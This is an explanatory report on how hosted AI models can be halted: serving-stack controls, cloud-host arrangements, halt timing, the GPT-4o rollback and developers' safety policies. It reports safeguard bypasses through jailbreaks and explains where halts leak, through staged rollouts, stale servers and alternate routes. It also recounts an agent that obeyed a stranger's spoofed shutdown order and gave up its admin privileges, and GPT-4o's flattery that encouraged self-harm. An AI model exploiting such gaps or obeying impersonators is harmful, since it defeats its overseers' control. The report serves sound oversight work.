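# Where a Hosted Frontier AI Model Can Be Halted, and Who Controls Each Point

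## How a hosted model reaches its users, and what it means to halt it

A hosted AI model runs on servers operated by its developer or a cloud company, and people and programs use it over a network. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini reach most of their users this way. The developer is the company that trained the model and controls its release, but other companies usually help provide the service. A cloud host may run the model on its own machines, a reseller may pass requests along, and another firm may own the application the user sees. A data-centre operator provides the building, cooling and power for the servers. Each of these parties can stop some use of the model, but few can stop all of it.

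A halt is any act that ends some use of a model, from suspending one account to stopping every running copy. A halting point is a place in the chain where some party can do this. Policy debates more often use the term "kill switch", which *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) defines as a means of rapidly shutting down processes that seem to be contributing to a harmful event. Refineries and chemical plants have long had such systems. For AI, *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Frazier, 2026) finds it still unclear who would activate the switch and what it would shut off. The question became practical in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic, the developer of Claude, to withdraw two models from all users (Perez, *The Law of Stop*, 2026).

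### The path of one request

Suppose a lawyer types a question into a contract-drafting application. The firm that sells the application is the deployer, an organisation that uses a model in its own work or product. The firm's server adds standing instructions to the question and attaches an access key, a secret string that the receiving company uses to identify and bill the account. The server then sends everything to an endpoint, the network address where a company accepts requests for a model. The deployer is in control up to this point and can end its customers' use of the model by removing the feature.

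The endpoint may belong to a reseller, a company that passes requests on to a model it neither trained nor runs. The reseller typically forwards the question under its own key, so the developer deals with one large customer and may not know about the lawyer. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an incident-response framework for AI developers, warns that users of downstream applications are harder to identify than paying customers.

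The endpoint may instead belong to a cloud host. A customer of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, can reach the same Claude model through two services that differ in who runs it. In the first, described in Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS*, AWS checks the customer's credentials and handles billing, while Anthropic runs the model and sets the rate limits. In the second, Amazon Bedrock, AWS also runs the model and sets the rate limits. Bedrock keeps each developer's models in deployment accounts that the developers cannot enter, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*.

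The serving stack behind the endpoint consists of the software and servers that take in requests, check them, pass them to running copies of the model and return the output. Requests enter through the gateway, which checks the key, applies the rate limits and picks a server. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) describes the gateway as a "mission-critical control plane", largely because the choice of server affects speed. A server that has already processed the same opening text can begin its answer in milliseconds instead of seconds. The gateway also matters for halts, because a single rule there applies to all the traffic behind it.

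The gateway passes the lawyer's question to a running copy of the model. A model consists of weights, the trained numbers that determine its output. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough processors can run the model. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference. *A Year in LLM Serving* (Nixon, Durbin and colleagues, 2026) divides inference into a prefill phase, in which the system processes the whole prompt, and a decode phase, in which the model generates the answer piece by piece. Large models do not fit on one processor, so operators split the weights across several graphics processors (GPUs), which synchronise their results as they go (*WarmServe*, 2025).

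A popular model runs in many copies at once. *Decomposing Predictive Kubernetes Autoscaling for Large Language Model Serving* (2026) models a system in which a load balancer sends each request to the copy with the shortest queue. Stopping one copy in that system would slow the service a little but not end anyone's access. Nixon and colleagues report that over one year a single commercial platform handled 6.12 billion requests from 314,970 users to 9,174 models, on 875,921 serving instances. The platform recorded the endpoint, user, model and instance for every request, and an operator can use any of these four to target a halt.

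The processors sit in a data centre, which may belong to the developer, a cloud host or a specialist landlord. The same company can operate at both ends of the path, as in Claude Platform on AWS, where Amazon's cloud checks the customer's credentials and also supplies the machines on which Anthropic runs the model. A utility supplies the electricity, but it cannot necessarily shut down a data centre by disconnecting it from the grid. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power.

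The answer then travels back through the same companies to the lawyer's screen. An application can also be an agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly and carries out its instructions with tools such as a browser or a command line. Perez stresses that a model's output becomes an action only through the program that executes it. When a user asks for an email to be sent, the model outputs a request to send it, and the program that holds the email account sends it. Whoever controls that program or the account can therefore stop the action by revoking a credential, whatever the model outputs. Agents can also work without waiting for a person between steps. On Claude Platform on AWS, a session of Anthropic's managed agents can run for six hours without user input before it needs fresh authentication. On Anthropic's own platform, such sessions have no time limit.

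### Hosted and published weights

A developer can withdraw a hosted model because every request to it needs a server that an identifiable company runs. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a hosting developer can do after release: monitor use, limit request rates, revoke access, update safeguards, and discontinue the model. Once someone downloads the weights, the developer can no longer do any of these things to that copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) calls models whose weights anyone may freely download "open-weight" models.

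*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two releases by OpenAI. In April 2025 the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. The company also published the weights of another model, gpt-oss-120b, which people now download more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI cannot reverse that release, because it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a host can roll out a fix to everyone, while the developer of an open-weight model cannot guarantee that users will adopt one.

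For some users this permanence is an advantage. A hospital or research group that runs a downloaded model privately doesn't have to worry that a company will withdraw it. Companies also host open-weight models, and they can halt their own service. The platform in Nixon and colleagues' study serves open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot (maker of Kimi). If it dropped them, its customers would lose a convenient supplier, but the weights would remain on other machines that hold copies.

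A developer can withdraw a hosted model only while the weights stay with parties it can reach. If the weights were stolen or leaked, the developer could no longer withdraw the model, just as if it had published them. O'Brien and colleagues therefore advise developers to take particular care where partner companies have access to the weights.

### The scope of a halt

Perez objects to the image of the kill switch because it implies that a machine is either running or stopped. In practice, a halt can be limited to certain users, functions, regions, hosts or copies. O'Brien and colleagues sort the measures open to a developer into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and use cases, with full shutdown as the last resort. They wrote in 2023 for a developer that controls access to its own model, and they don't list limits on a single region or host. Both should be added now that several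 companies run copies of the same model.

| Scope | Example of a halt | What still runs |
|---|---|---|
| One request | A filter blocks an answer that looks like malware | The same user's next request |
| One account | The operator of the gateway revokes an access key | All other accounts |
| One function | The developer switches off web browsing or fine-tuning (further training on a user's own data) | Ordinary questions and answers |
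| One region | The operator closes the endpoint for one region | Endpoints in other regions |
| One host | AWS stops serving a model on Bedrock | The developer's own service and other hosts |
| One model version | The developer puts the previous version back | All other versions |
| Every copy | The developer and all hosts stop every running copy | No copy, though the weights remain in storage |

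A customer can sometimes get around a halt at one host without anyone's help by using failover, the automatic transfer of requests to another server, site, host or model when one stops responding. Anthropic tells customers that Claude Platform on AWS draws on a separate pool of capacity from both Bedrock and Anthropic's own service, and that they can run work on more than one of these and fail over between them.

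Deployers can also halt a model for only their own users by blocking access to it, while it keeps running for everyone else. After President Trump told all federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's technology, the leadership of the Department of Homeland Security called for firewall blocks against Anthropic's tools for all of the department's users, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The court found that the government's campaign against the company was unlawful retaliation.

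A halt with a wider scope has greater side effects. O'Brien and colleagues expect that a full shutdown would break applications that depend on the model and could lead to deaths in some industries. They recommend narrower measures when those are enough, and fallback systems for customers whose work is safety-critical.

Halting a model is different from retiring it, which means permanently ending a version's service as planned, normally after a period of notice in which the version keeps working. Anthropic marks Claude Sonnet 4.5 as deprecated, meaning it will be retired later, but still lists it as available on Claude Platform on AWS. Deleting the weights goes further than halting or retiring a model. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish taking a model off the market, cutting power to the machines that host it, and decommissioning it, which can include destroying the data or the hardware. After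 a market withdrawal or a power cut, the weights remain in storage, and the operator can load them and resume service. If the developer destroys every copy, it would have to train the model again.

### Capacity and authority

Capacity is the technical ability to halt a model, and authority is the legal or contractual right to halt it or order it halted. Perez makes the same distinction between "technical affordances" and "interruption authority". Real cases show that a party can have one without the other.

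Anthropic had the authority to limit how the US Department of War used its models, but not the capacity to enforce those limits. Since March 2025 the department has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security users, through partner companies' platforms. The usage policy forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that this was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic could not enforce by technical means. It also found that Anthropic had no direct view of how the department used the model and could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after deployment. The evidence came from Anthropic, which had an interest in denying such control, but the government did not rebut it. Anthropic could not halt the copies in its customer's systems even though Claude Gov's weights were never public.

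Perez cites an experiment with agents that shows the opposite case. A stranger with no right to halt an agent changed his display name to match its owner's and told it to shut down. The agent had no check to verify who he was, and it complied, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges.

### How long a halt takes

When the company with the authority to order a halt is not the company with the capacity to perform it, the order has to travel between them. The total time therefore has four parts:

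Total time = detection + decision + passing the order on + execution

Detection time runs from the start of the problem until someone who can act learns of it. Decision time is how long a party then takes to decide on a halt. Passing on the order ends when it reaches whoever can carry it out, and execution then lasts until the targeted use has stopped. If the company receiving the order must make its own decision before acting, its decision time counts too.

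On 14 December 2025, a routing error at Anthropic cut requests off from the servers behind Claude Opus 4.5 and the Sonnet models for 78 minutes, according to the company's *Elevated errors across many models* (2025). This was in effect an accidental halt, and engineers ended it by reversing the faulty setting. Finding the cause seems to have taken much longer than reversing it, since the public status page still listed the cause as under investigation after 71 minutes. The page is only a rough guide to the timing, because the notice that engineers had identified the fault went up three minutes after service had recovered.

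A second company can add far more delay than that. In a hypothetical case, customers of a cloud host begin using a model to break into other companies at 09:00 on a Monday.

- The developer's staff notice at 10:30 and decide at 14:30 that the host should stop serving the model.
- The order reaches the right desk at the host at 15:00.
- The host's lawyers read the contract, its managers ask which customers depend on the model, and the host agrees at 08:50 on Tuesday.
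- Its engineers need ten minutes, and the last copy stops at 09:00.

The halt took 24 hours, and less than one per cent of that was technical work. Engineers who worked twice as fast would save five minutes. A contract that obliged the host to act on notice and raise its objections afterwards would save 17 hours and 50 minutes, cutting the total to 6 hours and 10 minutes. If the developer had to send the same order to several hosts at once, the halt would take as long as the slowest host took.

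## Controls inside the developer's serving stack

A developer that serves its own model can halt it in its serving stack without another company's consent. It can act on one answer, the whole service or anything in between, mostly by changing settings in software it already runs. *Deployment corrections*, a 2023 framework by O'Brien and colleagues, introduced the idea of grading these controls so that a company has choices between full service and none. It takes much of its list from an earlier appendix on safety controls by Shevlane and others, and adds a plan for preparing and using the controls. O'Brien and colleagues had found very little public work on what a company should do about a dangerous model after releasing it.

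The framework treats the controls as a toolbox. In an emergency, for example, a developer could shut out the public and keep serving an allowlist, a set of customers it has approved in advance, such as emergency services. Developers publish little about which employees hold these powers, but in large online services the arrangement usually looks like this:

| Control | What goes in | What the user sees | Who can usually do it |
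|---|---|---|---|
| Block a request | The text, and a score above which software blocks it | A refusal, or an answer that breaks off | Software; safety staff set the score |
| Send it to a weaker model | The text, a score and the name of a substitute | An answer, perhaps a worse one | Software; safety staff set the rule |
| Limit request rates | A maximum per minute, hour or day | An error asking the user to wait | Software; engineers on call change the limit |
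| Suspend an account or key | The account or key | A failed login, or an error on every request | Staff who enforce the usage rules |
| Disable a tool or function | A setting for that function | The same model without, say, web search | Product engineers |
| Redirect a model name | The name and an earlier version | The same name, with different behaviour | Engineers who manage releases |
| Close the endpoint | A rule that rejects all requests for the model | An error on every request | Engineers on call, with a manager's approval |
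| Stop the running copies | A target of zero copies | Broken answers, then errors | Infrastructure engineers, with senior approval |
| Lock or delete the weights | A change of permissions, or a deletion order | Nothing new if the copies have already stopped | A small group, acting jointly |

### Blocking, diverting and slowing requests

The narrowest control relies on a classifier, a model trained to recognise one kind of content, such as instructions for making a pathogen. It scores the user's prompt, or the answer as the main model writes it. If the score is too high, the serving stack withholds the answer or stops it partway. In plans from October 2024, Anthropic described a classifier that updates its score while the main model is still writing, so users don't have to wait for a check at the end. A slower check would follow, in which a model that uses little compute scans the content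 and passes anything suspicious to a stronger one. By then the user may have read the answer, but staff can still act on the account.

O'Brien and colleagues would leave this kind of halt to software. A person might decide to block the design of a new pathogen only after a user had received it. Staff instead decide in advance the classifier score at which blocking starts. A lower threshold stops more dangerous answers but also blocks more legitimate questions from students and researchers.

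Sending a request to a weaker model inconveniences a legitimate user less than refusing it. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers diverted requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model, according to Perez. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. The difference between the public and restricted products therefore depended on the classifiers working. Within three days of the release, the US government ordered restrictions on both models, citing a way to bypass the safeguards.

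Anthropic planned in 2024 to retrain its classifiers on each new jailbreak (a prompt that gets around safeguards), and to change the model's standing instructions if a patch was not ready. This works only if the developer can patch jailbreaks as quickly as they appear. In a hypothetical scenario by O'Brien and colleagues, attackers use a leaked model to produce jailbreaks faster than a developer can patch them, and the developer has to withdraw its own model altogether.

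A rate limit caps the number of requests a key can send in a given period. The gateway counts requests and rejects any over the limit. The 2023 framework extends the idea to how many calls a model makes to other programs, how many people use it and how many applications are built on it. Rate limits work best against harms that need volume, such as mass-produced disinformation. They do little when a single answer is enough to cause harm, and a person with several keys can multiply the limit.

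O'Brien and colleagues also describe a case in which a rate limit was unintentionally holding back agents. A developer raises its hourly limit at its customers' request. Agents that used to stall a few minutes into each hour now run properly, and someone uses them to destabilise a small country's government. The developer restores the limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist. It needs several months to identify the culprits and add other safeguards before it can lift the limit again.

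### Suspending accounts and disabling functions

Staff suspend a key by marking it as invalid, and the gateway then rejects every request that carries it. This may not take effect immediately, because servers often store the result of a recent key check to save time, and they accept the key until that result expires. A suspended user can come back under another name. If the key belongs to a reseller, suspending it cuts off all the reseller's customers.

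A developer can select users only by characteristics it has on record. Perez recounts that a government order covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not separate them from its other users, so its June 2026 withdrawal affected everyone.

Sometimes staff delay a suspension on purpose. O'Brien and colleagues note that security analysts may leave an attacker's access in place until they know the attacker's identity and goals and how to prevent a return. Harm can continue in the meantime, so the delay makes sense only when the attacker is doing little damage.

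The developer can disable a function without closing the account. If it runs a web-search tool, for instance, it can remove the tool from the list the model receives and make its servers reject any remaining calls. It cannot do this for tools that run on a customer's own machines, and the change does not undo actions an agent has already begun. The developer can also withdraw fine-tuned versions, reset long sessions, or shorten the context window, which is the amount of text the model can process at once. Prompts longer than the new limit then fail.

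### Changing versions, closing the endpoint and stopping copies

Customers usually request a model by a general name, which the gateway translates into a particular version. An engineer can respond to a fault in that version by changing the translation so that new requests go to an earlier one, and customers don't have to change their programs. If no copies of the earlier version are running, the operator must first find free processors and load its weights. The change doesn't affect requests that give the faulty version's exact name. It also doesn't help if the earlier version has the same fault, which is why O'Brien and colleagues allow for withdrawing several versions at once.

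Closing the endpoint goes further by making the gateway reject every request for the model. The copies stay loaded, so the operator can restore service by removing the rule. The rule can also be limited to one country, as when OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It does not stop requests that reach the copies by another route. A developer may have a second gateway for its own applications, a queue of large jobs it has already accepted, or internal tools that bypass the public endpoint. Copies run by cloud hosts have their own gateways.

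To stop the copies themselves, an engineer must set the target number of copies to zero in the orchestration software, which keeps that number running. If the engineer only shuts down a copy, the software handles the loss as a fault and starts another. Resuming service after setting the target to zero takes longer than reopening an endpoint, because each new copy has to load the weights again.

Locking the weights means removing permission to read the stored files. This prevents new copies of the model from starting, but copies already running hold the weights in memory, so a full halt also requires shutting them down. Deleting the weights is harder to complete because backups and fine-tuned versions may survive elsewhere, and the company could lose the model through a mistake.

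Few employees should be able to lock or delete the weights. In its 2024 plans, Anthropic described temporary access to weights that requires a hardware check, a stated reason and another employee's approval. These rules protect against theft, but they could delay an emergency halt at night if they also apply to locking. It would therefore make sense to require several people to read or delete the weights but only one to lock them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a moratorium could follow any full shutdown, keeping the model offline until an independent review approves its return.

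### How a change spreads across servers

Most of these controls are configuration values that determine which keys, models and tools each server accepts. An engineer changes a value in one central place, and the change must then reach hundreds of servers. Some systems send it out immediately, while in others each server checks for changes at regular intervals. Until a server receives the new value, it applies the old one, so a user who gets an error may succeed on a second try if the request reaches a server that hasn't updated.

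Engineers often deliberately roll out a change in stages, applying it to a few servers and checking for errors before extending it to the rest. This caution is justified, as Anthropic's routing error of December 2025 showed. But if an emergency halt is rolled out this way, most servers keep accepting requests while engineers monitor the first few servers.

Suppose 400 gateway servers together admit 1,000 requests a second for one model. Each server checks for changes once a minute, and the checks are spread evenly across the minute. At 12:00 an engineer saves a rule that rejects every request for that model.

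- If every server may apply the rule at its next check, the last one closes at 12:01. The servers admit about 30,000 requests in that minute.
- If one per cent of the servers may apply it from 12:00, ten per cent from 12:10 and the rest from 12:20, the last one closes at 12:21. By then the servers have admitted about 1.16 million requests.

Suppose two of the 400 servers have lost contact with the central store. They will keep admitting five requests a second until someone removes them, even though the engineer's screen shows the new rule as saved. To confirm a halt, the operator has to count the requests that still reach the copies of the model.

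### Finishing or cutting off running requests

When the last gateway server closes, copies of the model are still working on requests they received earlier. The operator can let these requests finish, which is called draining, or cut them off. Draining gives users complete answers. It helps an agent less, because the agent's next request fails and its task stops partway in either case. If the answers are dangerous, draining also delivers the remaining ones to users.

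The number of requests in progress at any moment follows from a simple formula:

Requests in progress = requests arriving per second × average duration in seconds

In the same example, suppose 99 per cent of requests take 20 seconds and one per cent take ten minutes. The average request then takes 25.8 seconds, and 25,800 requests are in progress at 12:00. If the gateway closes over the next minute, the number falls to 9,000 by 12:01, because most of the short requests have finished and fewer new ones have arrived.

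| What the operator does | When the last answer ends | Answers cut off |
|---|---|---|
| Closes the gateway and lets every request finish | 12:11 | None |
| Closes the gateway and allows two more minutes | 12:03 | 4,500 |
| Closes the gateway, then stops the copies | 12:01 | 9,000 |
| Stops the copies without waiting for the gateway | Seconds after 12:00 | 25,800 |

A two-minute limit saves all the short answers and some of the long ones, so it is a sensible default for a fault that is annoying or costly. If a model is giving out weapon designs, the operator should stop the copies at once and accept 25,800 broken answers. The slowest combination, a staged change followed by full draining, would end at 12:31. The same order can take a few seconds or half an hour on identical equipment, depending on choices a company can make in advance.

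### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

Developers rarely publish how long they take to halt a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a day-by-day account of the best-documented case, the withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o update.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | Began releasing the update |
| Friday 25 April | Completed the release |
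| Sunday 27 April | Concluded that the model's behaviour was unacceptable; changed its system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | Began returning all traffic to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Reached the end of a rollback that took about 24 hours |

The system prompt consists of standing instructions that the developer places before each conversation. Changing it left the faulty version running but reduced much of the harm while OpenAI prepared the rollback. OpenAI says the rollback took 24 hours because it was managing stability and avoiding new problems across the deployment. The company moved users in groups. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* reproduces a 29 April post in which chief executive Sam Altman said that all free users had the old version back and paid users were still waiting. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly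 users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

The 24 hours measure how long a careful replacement takes at that scale. OpenAI never tried to close the model, so they don't measure how quickly it could have done so. Users had one version or the other throughout, and the company had to keep enough copies of both running while traffic moved between them. Closing the model would not have required capacity for a substitute.

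Detecting the problem took longer than rolling back the update. OpenAI took about two days after the full release to conclude that something was wrong. It reports that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so the company released it. None of its pre-release tests measured flattery. OpenAI has since called the decision wrong and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good. The update stayed fully or partly in use for roughly four days after its release was complete, and a faster rollback would have shortened that period by at most one day.

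### Why developers hesitate

O'Brien and colleagues expected that developers would often be able to withdraw a model but choose not to. A withdrawal reduces revenue and damages the developer's reputation, and customers may switch permanently to a competitor. It can also breach a contract that guarantees minimum uptime. These harms grow as more customers build the model into their products. Microsoft and Meta each withdrew a model before many customers could come to depend on it. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it produced false information.

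Competition also discourages withdrawal, because a company that withdraws a model loses revenue while a less careful rival picks up its customers. Managers may also doubt that a withdrawal would achieve much if an open-weight model is likely to reach the same abilities soon. Staff who see too many false alarms begin to ignore alarms, and a company that withdraws its model on every alarm will soon lose its customers.

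Most of the framework's remedies are steps a developer takes in advance. Contracts should allow emergency restrictions and excuse the resulting downtime. Safety-critical customers can fall back on an older model, conventional software or a human operator. The developer should also write down who may order a halt. O'Brien and colleagues don't specify who that should be, but they cite Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to pause the work.

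Their third scenario shows how this affects decision time. At 1 a.m., a model starts giving answers unrelated to users' questions. When more than 3% of answers draw complaints, software suspends access for everyone except essential customers. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that there was a hack, but it doesn't know the cause, and the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The written plan lets the team's leader shut the model down without waking them. If the plan had required waiting until 8 a.m. for their approval, essential customers would have used a compromised model for three more hours.

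The scenario is invented, and the framework includes no measurements of how companies behave. The GPT-4o case supports the framework in one respect, because signs that customers liked the product outweighed expert testers' doubts. It's weaker evidence on shutdowns, since OpenAI had a good earlier version and little reason to take the service away.

### What company policies commit to

Companies could reduce this hesitation by committing in advance. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish frameworks on severe risks from their models, but Perez finds that these provide for delaying or withholding a model and not for halting one that is already running.

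Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, sets out two situations in which the company will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". In the first, Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. In the second, all relevant competitors have strong safety measures and Anthropic has yet to match them. Both apply only to "highly capable" models, which the policy defines as those able to replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost or to speed up AI progress dramatically. In other cases, the company "would strongly consider pausing development and/or deployment".

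Pausing deployment could include withdrawing a model from service, but under the policy Anthropic promises only to consider a pause. Every three to six months, it must publish a report on the risks of all its publicly deployed models and explain whether the benefits justify those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then decide on any resulting deployment plans. This gives them a regular occasion to consider halting a model, but no finding in the report obliges them to do so.

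An earlier version, 2.2, which took effect in May 2025, did contain such an obligation. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards than it had, Anthropic promised to first take a temporary measure, such as blocking certain answers or using a weaker model in one subject area. If no such measure was adequate, the company would "de-deploy the model" and replace it with a less capable one. If it could not protect the weights from theft, it would delete them. It also promised to rehearse incidents, including emergencies in which it would have to restrict access.

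Anthropic dropped these commitments when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. The first version had gone further, promising to pause development and deployment if safeguards were not ready in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The 2023 framework described the same competition problem, which Anthropic now gives as a reason for no longer binding itself. Anthropic can still withdraw a model, and it may rehearse doing so, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a published promise.

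Perez reports that under Google DeepMind's framework, the company withholds deployment if it judges before release that a model's risk is unacceptable. OpenAI's framework commits the company to "halt further development" when a model reaches the highest level of danger, until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached that level in cybersecurity. The company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and confined the model to isolated test environments, but development continued. Astra was not yet a public product, so the episode did not test whether OpenAI would withdraw a model already in public use.

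The closest current commitment on running models is outside the company frameworks, in the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers that sign the code agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model whose risks are unacceptable. Perez points out that each developer judges for itself whether its model's risks are unacceptable.

None of these documents, as he describes them, covers how long a halt would take. Microsoft's 2022 *Responsible AI Standard* requires product teams to describe how they would return to an earlier version, how they would turn features off, and how long each measure takes to reach all endpoints. The last figure is the time a change takes to spread across the servers, which a team can measure in a rehearsal. However, the requirement presupposes that the means of halting exist. Perez also mentions no upper limit on the time, so a team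 that reported 24 hours would apparently have complied.

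## Cloud hosts and model marketplaces

When a developer closes its own endpoint, copies of the model that a cloud company runs keep answering requests. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to other companies' models through online catalogues, where customers choose a model and pay for it on their existing cloud bill. The listings look alike, but the companies behind them divide the work in three ways:

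- In a host-run arrangement, the cloud host runs a copy of the model on its own servers.
- In a storefront arrangement, the host handles sign-in and billing, while the developer's servers answer the requests.
- In a rental arrangement, the developer rents servers from the host and runs everything on them itself.

### Which arrangement each offering uses

Amazon hosts and manages Bedrock, and Google hosts and manages Vertex AI, according to an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*. Google now calls Vertex AI the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, and Google Cloud sells Claude in two forms, "Google managed" and "Anthropic managed". In the older, Google-managed form, Google sets usage quotas, bills customers and governs how their data is handled, according to Anthropic's *Claude Models on Google Cloud (Google managed)*. In the Anthropic-managed form, customers sign in and pay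 through Google but use Anthropic's own platform.

Claude Platform on AWS is also a storefront. When AWS opened it to all customers in May, no other cloud provider offered access to Anthropic's own platform (AWS, 2026). Anthropic may run the model on machines other than Amazon's, and AWS warns customers that their requests may go to "Anthropic's primary cloud".

Microsoft Foundry, the model catalogue on Microsoft's Azure cloud, contains all three arrangements. Its OpenAI models are host-run. Microsoft keeps them in its own Azure environment, where they do not interact with any service that OpenAI operates, such as ChatGPT. Anthropic's *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes two options for Claude, and Anthropic operates the service in both. With "Hosted on Anthropic", the model runs on Anthropic's infrastructure and Microsoft acts as a storefront. With "Hosted on Azure", Microsoft is still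 the storefront, but Anthropic runs the model on Microsoft's infrastructure.

A Foundry customer may not notice whether a model runs on Azure or on Anthropic's infrastructure. Claude Opus 5.5 is available on both, but Foundry lists it only once, and the default settings select Azure. Foundry offers Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models only on Anthropic's infrastructure. On Bedrock, AWS runs Fable 5 itself.

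| | Host-run | Storefront | Rental |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main offerings | Amazon Bedrock; Claude on Google Cloud (Google managed); OpenAI models in Foundry | Claude Platform on AWS; Claude on Google Cloud (Anthropic managed); Claude in Foundry (hosted on Anthropic) | Claude in Foundry (hosted on Azure), which Microsoft also sells; a developer's own service on rented servers |
| Who controls the weights in use | The host | The developer | The developer, on the host's machines |
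| Who can remove the model from the catalogue | The host | The host | The host, if it also sells the model |
| Who can cut off one customer | The host | Either company | The developer, and the host if it also sells access |
| Can the developer stop the copies alone? | No, it must ask | Yes | Yes |
| What the host can see | Prompts and answers, within its own rules | Accounts, billing and the requests it passes on | Use of the machines, plus accounts if it sells access |
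| What a halt by the host leaves running | The developer's service and other hosts' copies | The developer's own service and its other storefronts | Copies on servers from other suppliers |

### Stopping a copy on another company's servers

According to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic*, Anthropic had to ask AWS to revoke Bedrock users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic could not do this alone because it cannot enter Bedrock's deployment accounts. Similarly, if OpenAI closed its own gateway, Microsoft's copies of its models in Foundry would keep running, since they don't depend on OpenAI's systems.

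To halt a model completely, the host also has to stop its customised versions. Bedrock customers can fine-tune some models on their own data, and under the AWS Service Terms (2026) the original developer cannot access the result. If the developer discovers a dangerous flaw in the original model, the customised versions may share it, and the developer would have to rely on AWS to find and stop them.

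Measures short of halting the model can also depend on the host. When AWS launched Fable 5, the safeguards on Bedrock diverted harmful prompts to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. If the classifiers that do this run inside AWS's accounts, Anthropic needs AWS to install every update. A patch for a new jailbreak could then reach Anthropic's own users before it reaches Bedrock users.

A request made through a storefront passes through two companies' systems, and either company can reject it. Responses from Claude in Foundry carry two tracking numbers, one of them from Azure's request-management software. Anthropic asks customers who need support to supply both so that staff can trace the request through both systems. Microsoft can refuse a customer's credentials without Anthropic's help, but the customer may still be able to open an account with Anthropic directly. If Anthropic stops the model,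 the storefront can no longer offer it.

A developer that rents machines from a cloud host can stop every copy of its model with its own orchestration software. The host can still suspend the developer's account or, where it owns the building, shut down the machines.

### What hosts can see, and the retention rule for Fable 5

A company that wants to cut off an abusive customer first has to notice the abuse. Before June 2026, prompts and answers on Bedrock stayed inside AWS, and model developers never saw them. InfoQ credits this guarantee with getting Bedrock through companies' legal and security reviews. AWS could use software to look for abuse, but it had no general record of conversations to search later.

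Anthropic changed this when it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. It required all prompts and answers to be kept for 30 days, with human review, for these models and later ones of similar ability. The stated purpose was to find misuse that doesn't show in a single exchange, such as an attack split into dozens of harmless-looking questions.

Bedrock customers had to accept a setting named `provider_data_share` before they could use either model. AWS warned them that their data would then "leave AWS's data and security boundary". Customers could change the setting only with a programming command, because AWS had not added it to its web console.

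Some customers objected. InfoQ quotes a practitioner in Germany who called the rule a "deal breaker". Another commenter, whose organisation held health data, asked whether Anthropic would sign the agreement the organisation legally needed before sharing that data. The security firm Securosis pointed out that AWS told customers the retained data would leave AWS, while Anthropic wrote on its support pages that the data would be inside the customer's AWS environment. Securosis thought both accounts could be true if Anthropic's reviewers read the data where it was stored.

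AWS has since taken over the review. It now keeps prompts and answers for Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for up to 30 days and does not share them with Anthropic, according to AWS's *Data retention*. Software checks all this traffic, and AWS staff may read what a classifier flags, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Customers in a programme for large enterprises are exempt from retention until 31 December 2026. AWS's legal terms changed at about the same time. ConductAtlas (2026), which tracks companies' terms, found a clause on transferring content to Anthropic in the 20 August version but not in the 1 September version.

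The new rule can speed up a halt that targets one customer, because AWS can now detect the abuse, decide what to do and suspend the account without passing an order to anyone. Dealing with a new jailbreak may take longer, because Anthropic maintains the safeguards but cannot read the Bedrock conversations in which they failed. AWS's terms let it share information about customers' use with developers only if the content is excluded. Anthropic would have to work from that information or wait until the same jailbreak appeared on its own service.

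The retention rule also lets customers block a model for themselves. If a company allows only the zero-retention setting across all its AWS accounts, Bedrock rejects its requests to Fable 5. Older models such as Opus 4.8 still work because they do not require retention.

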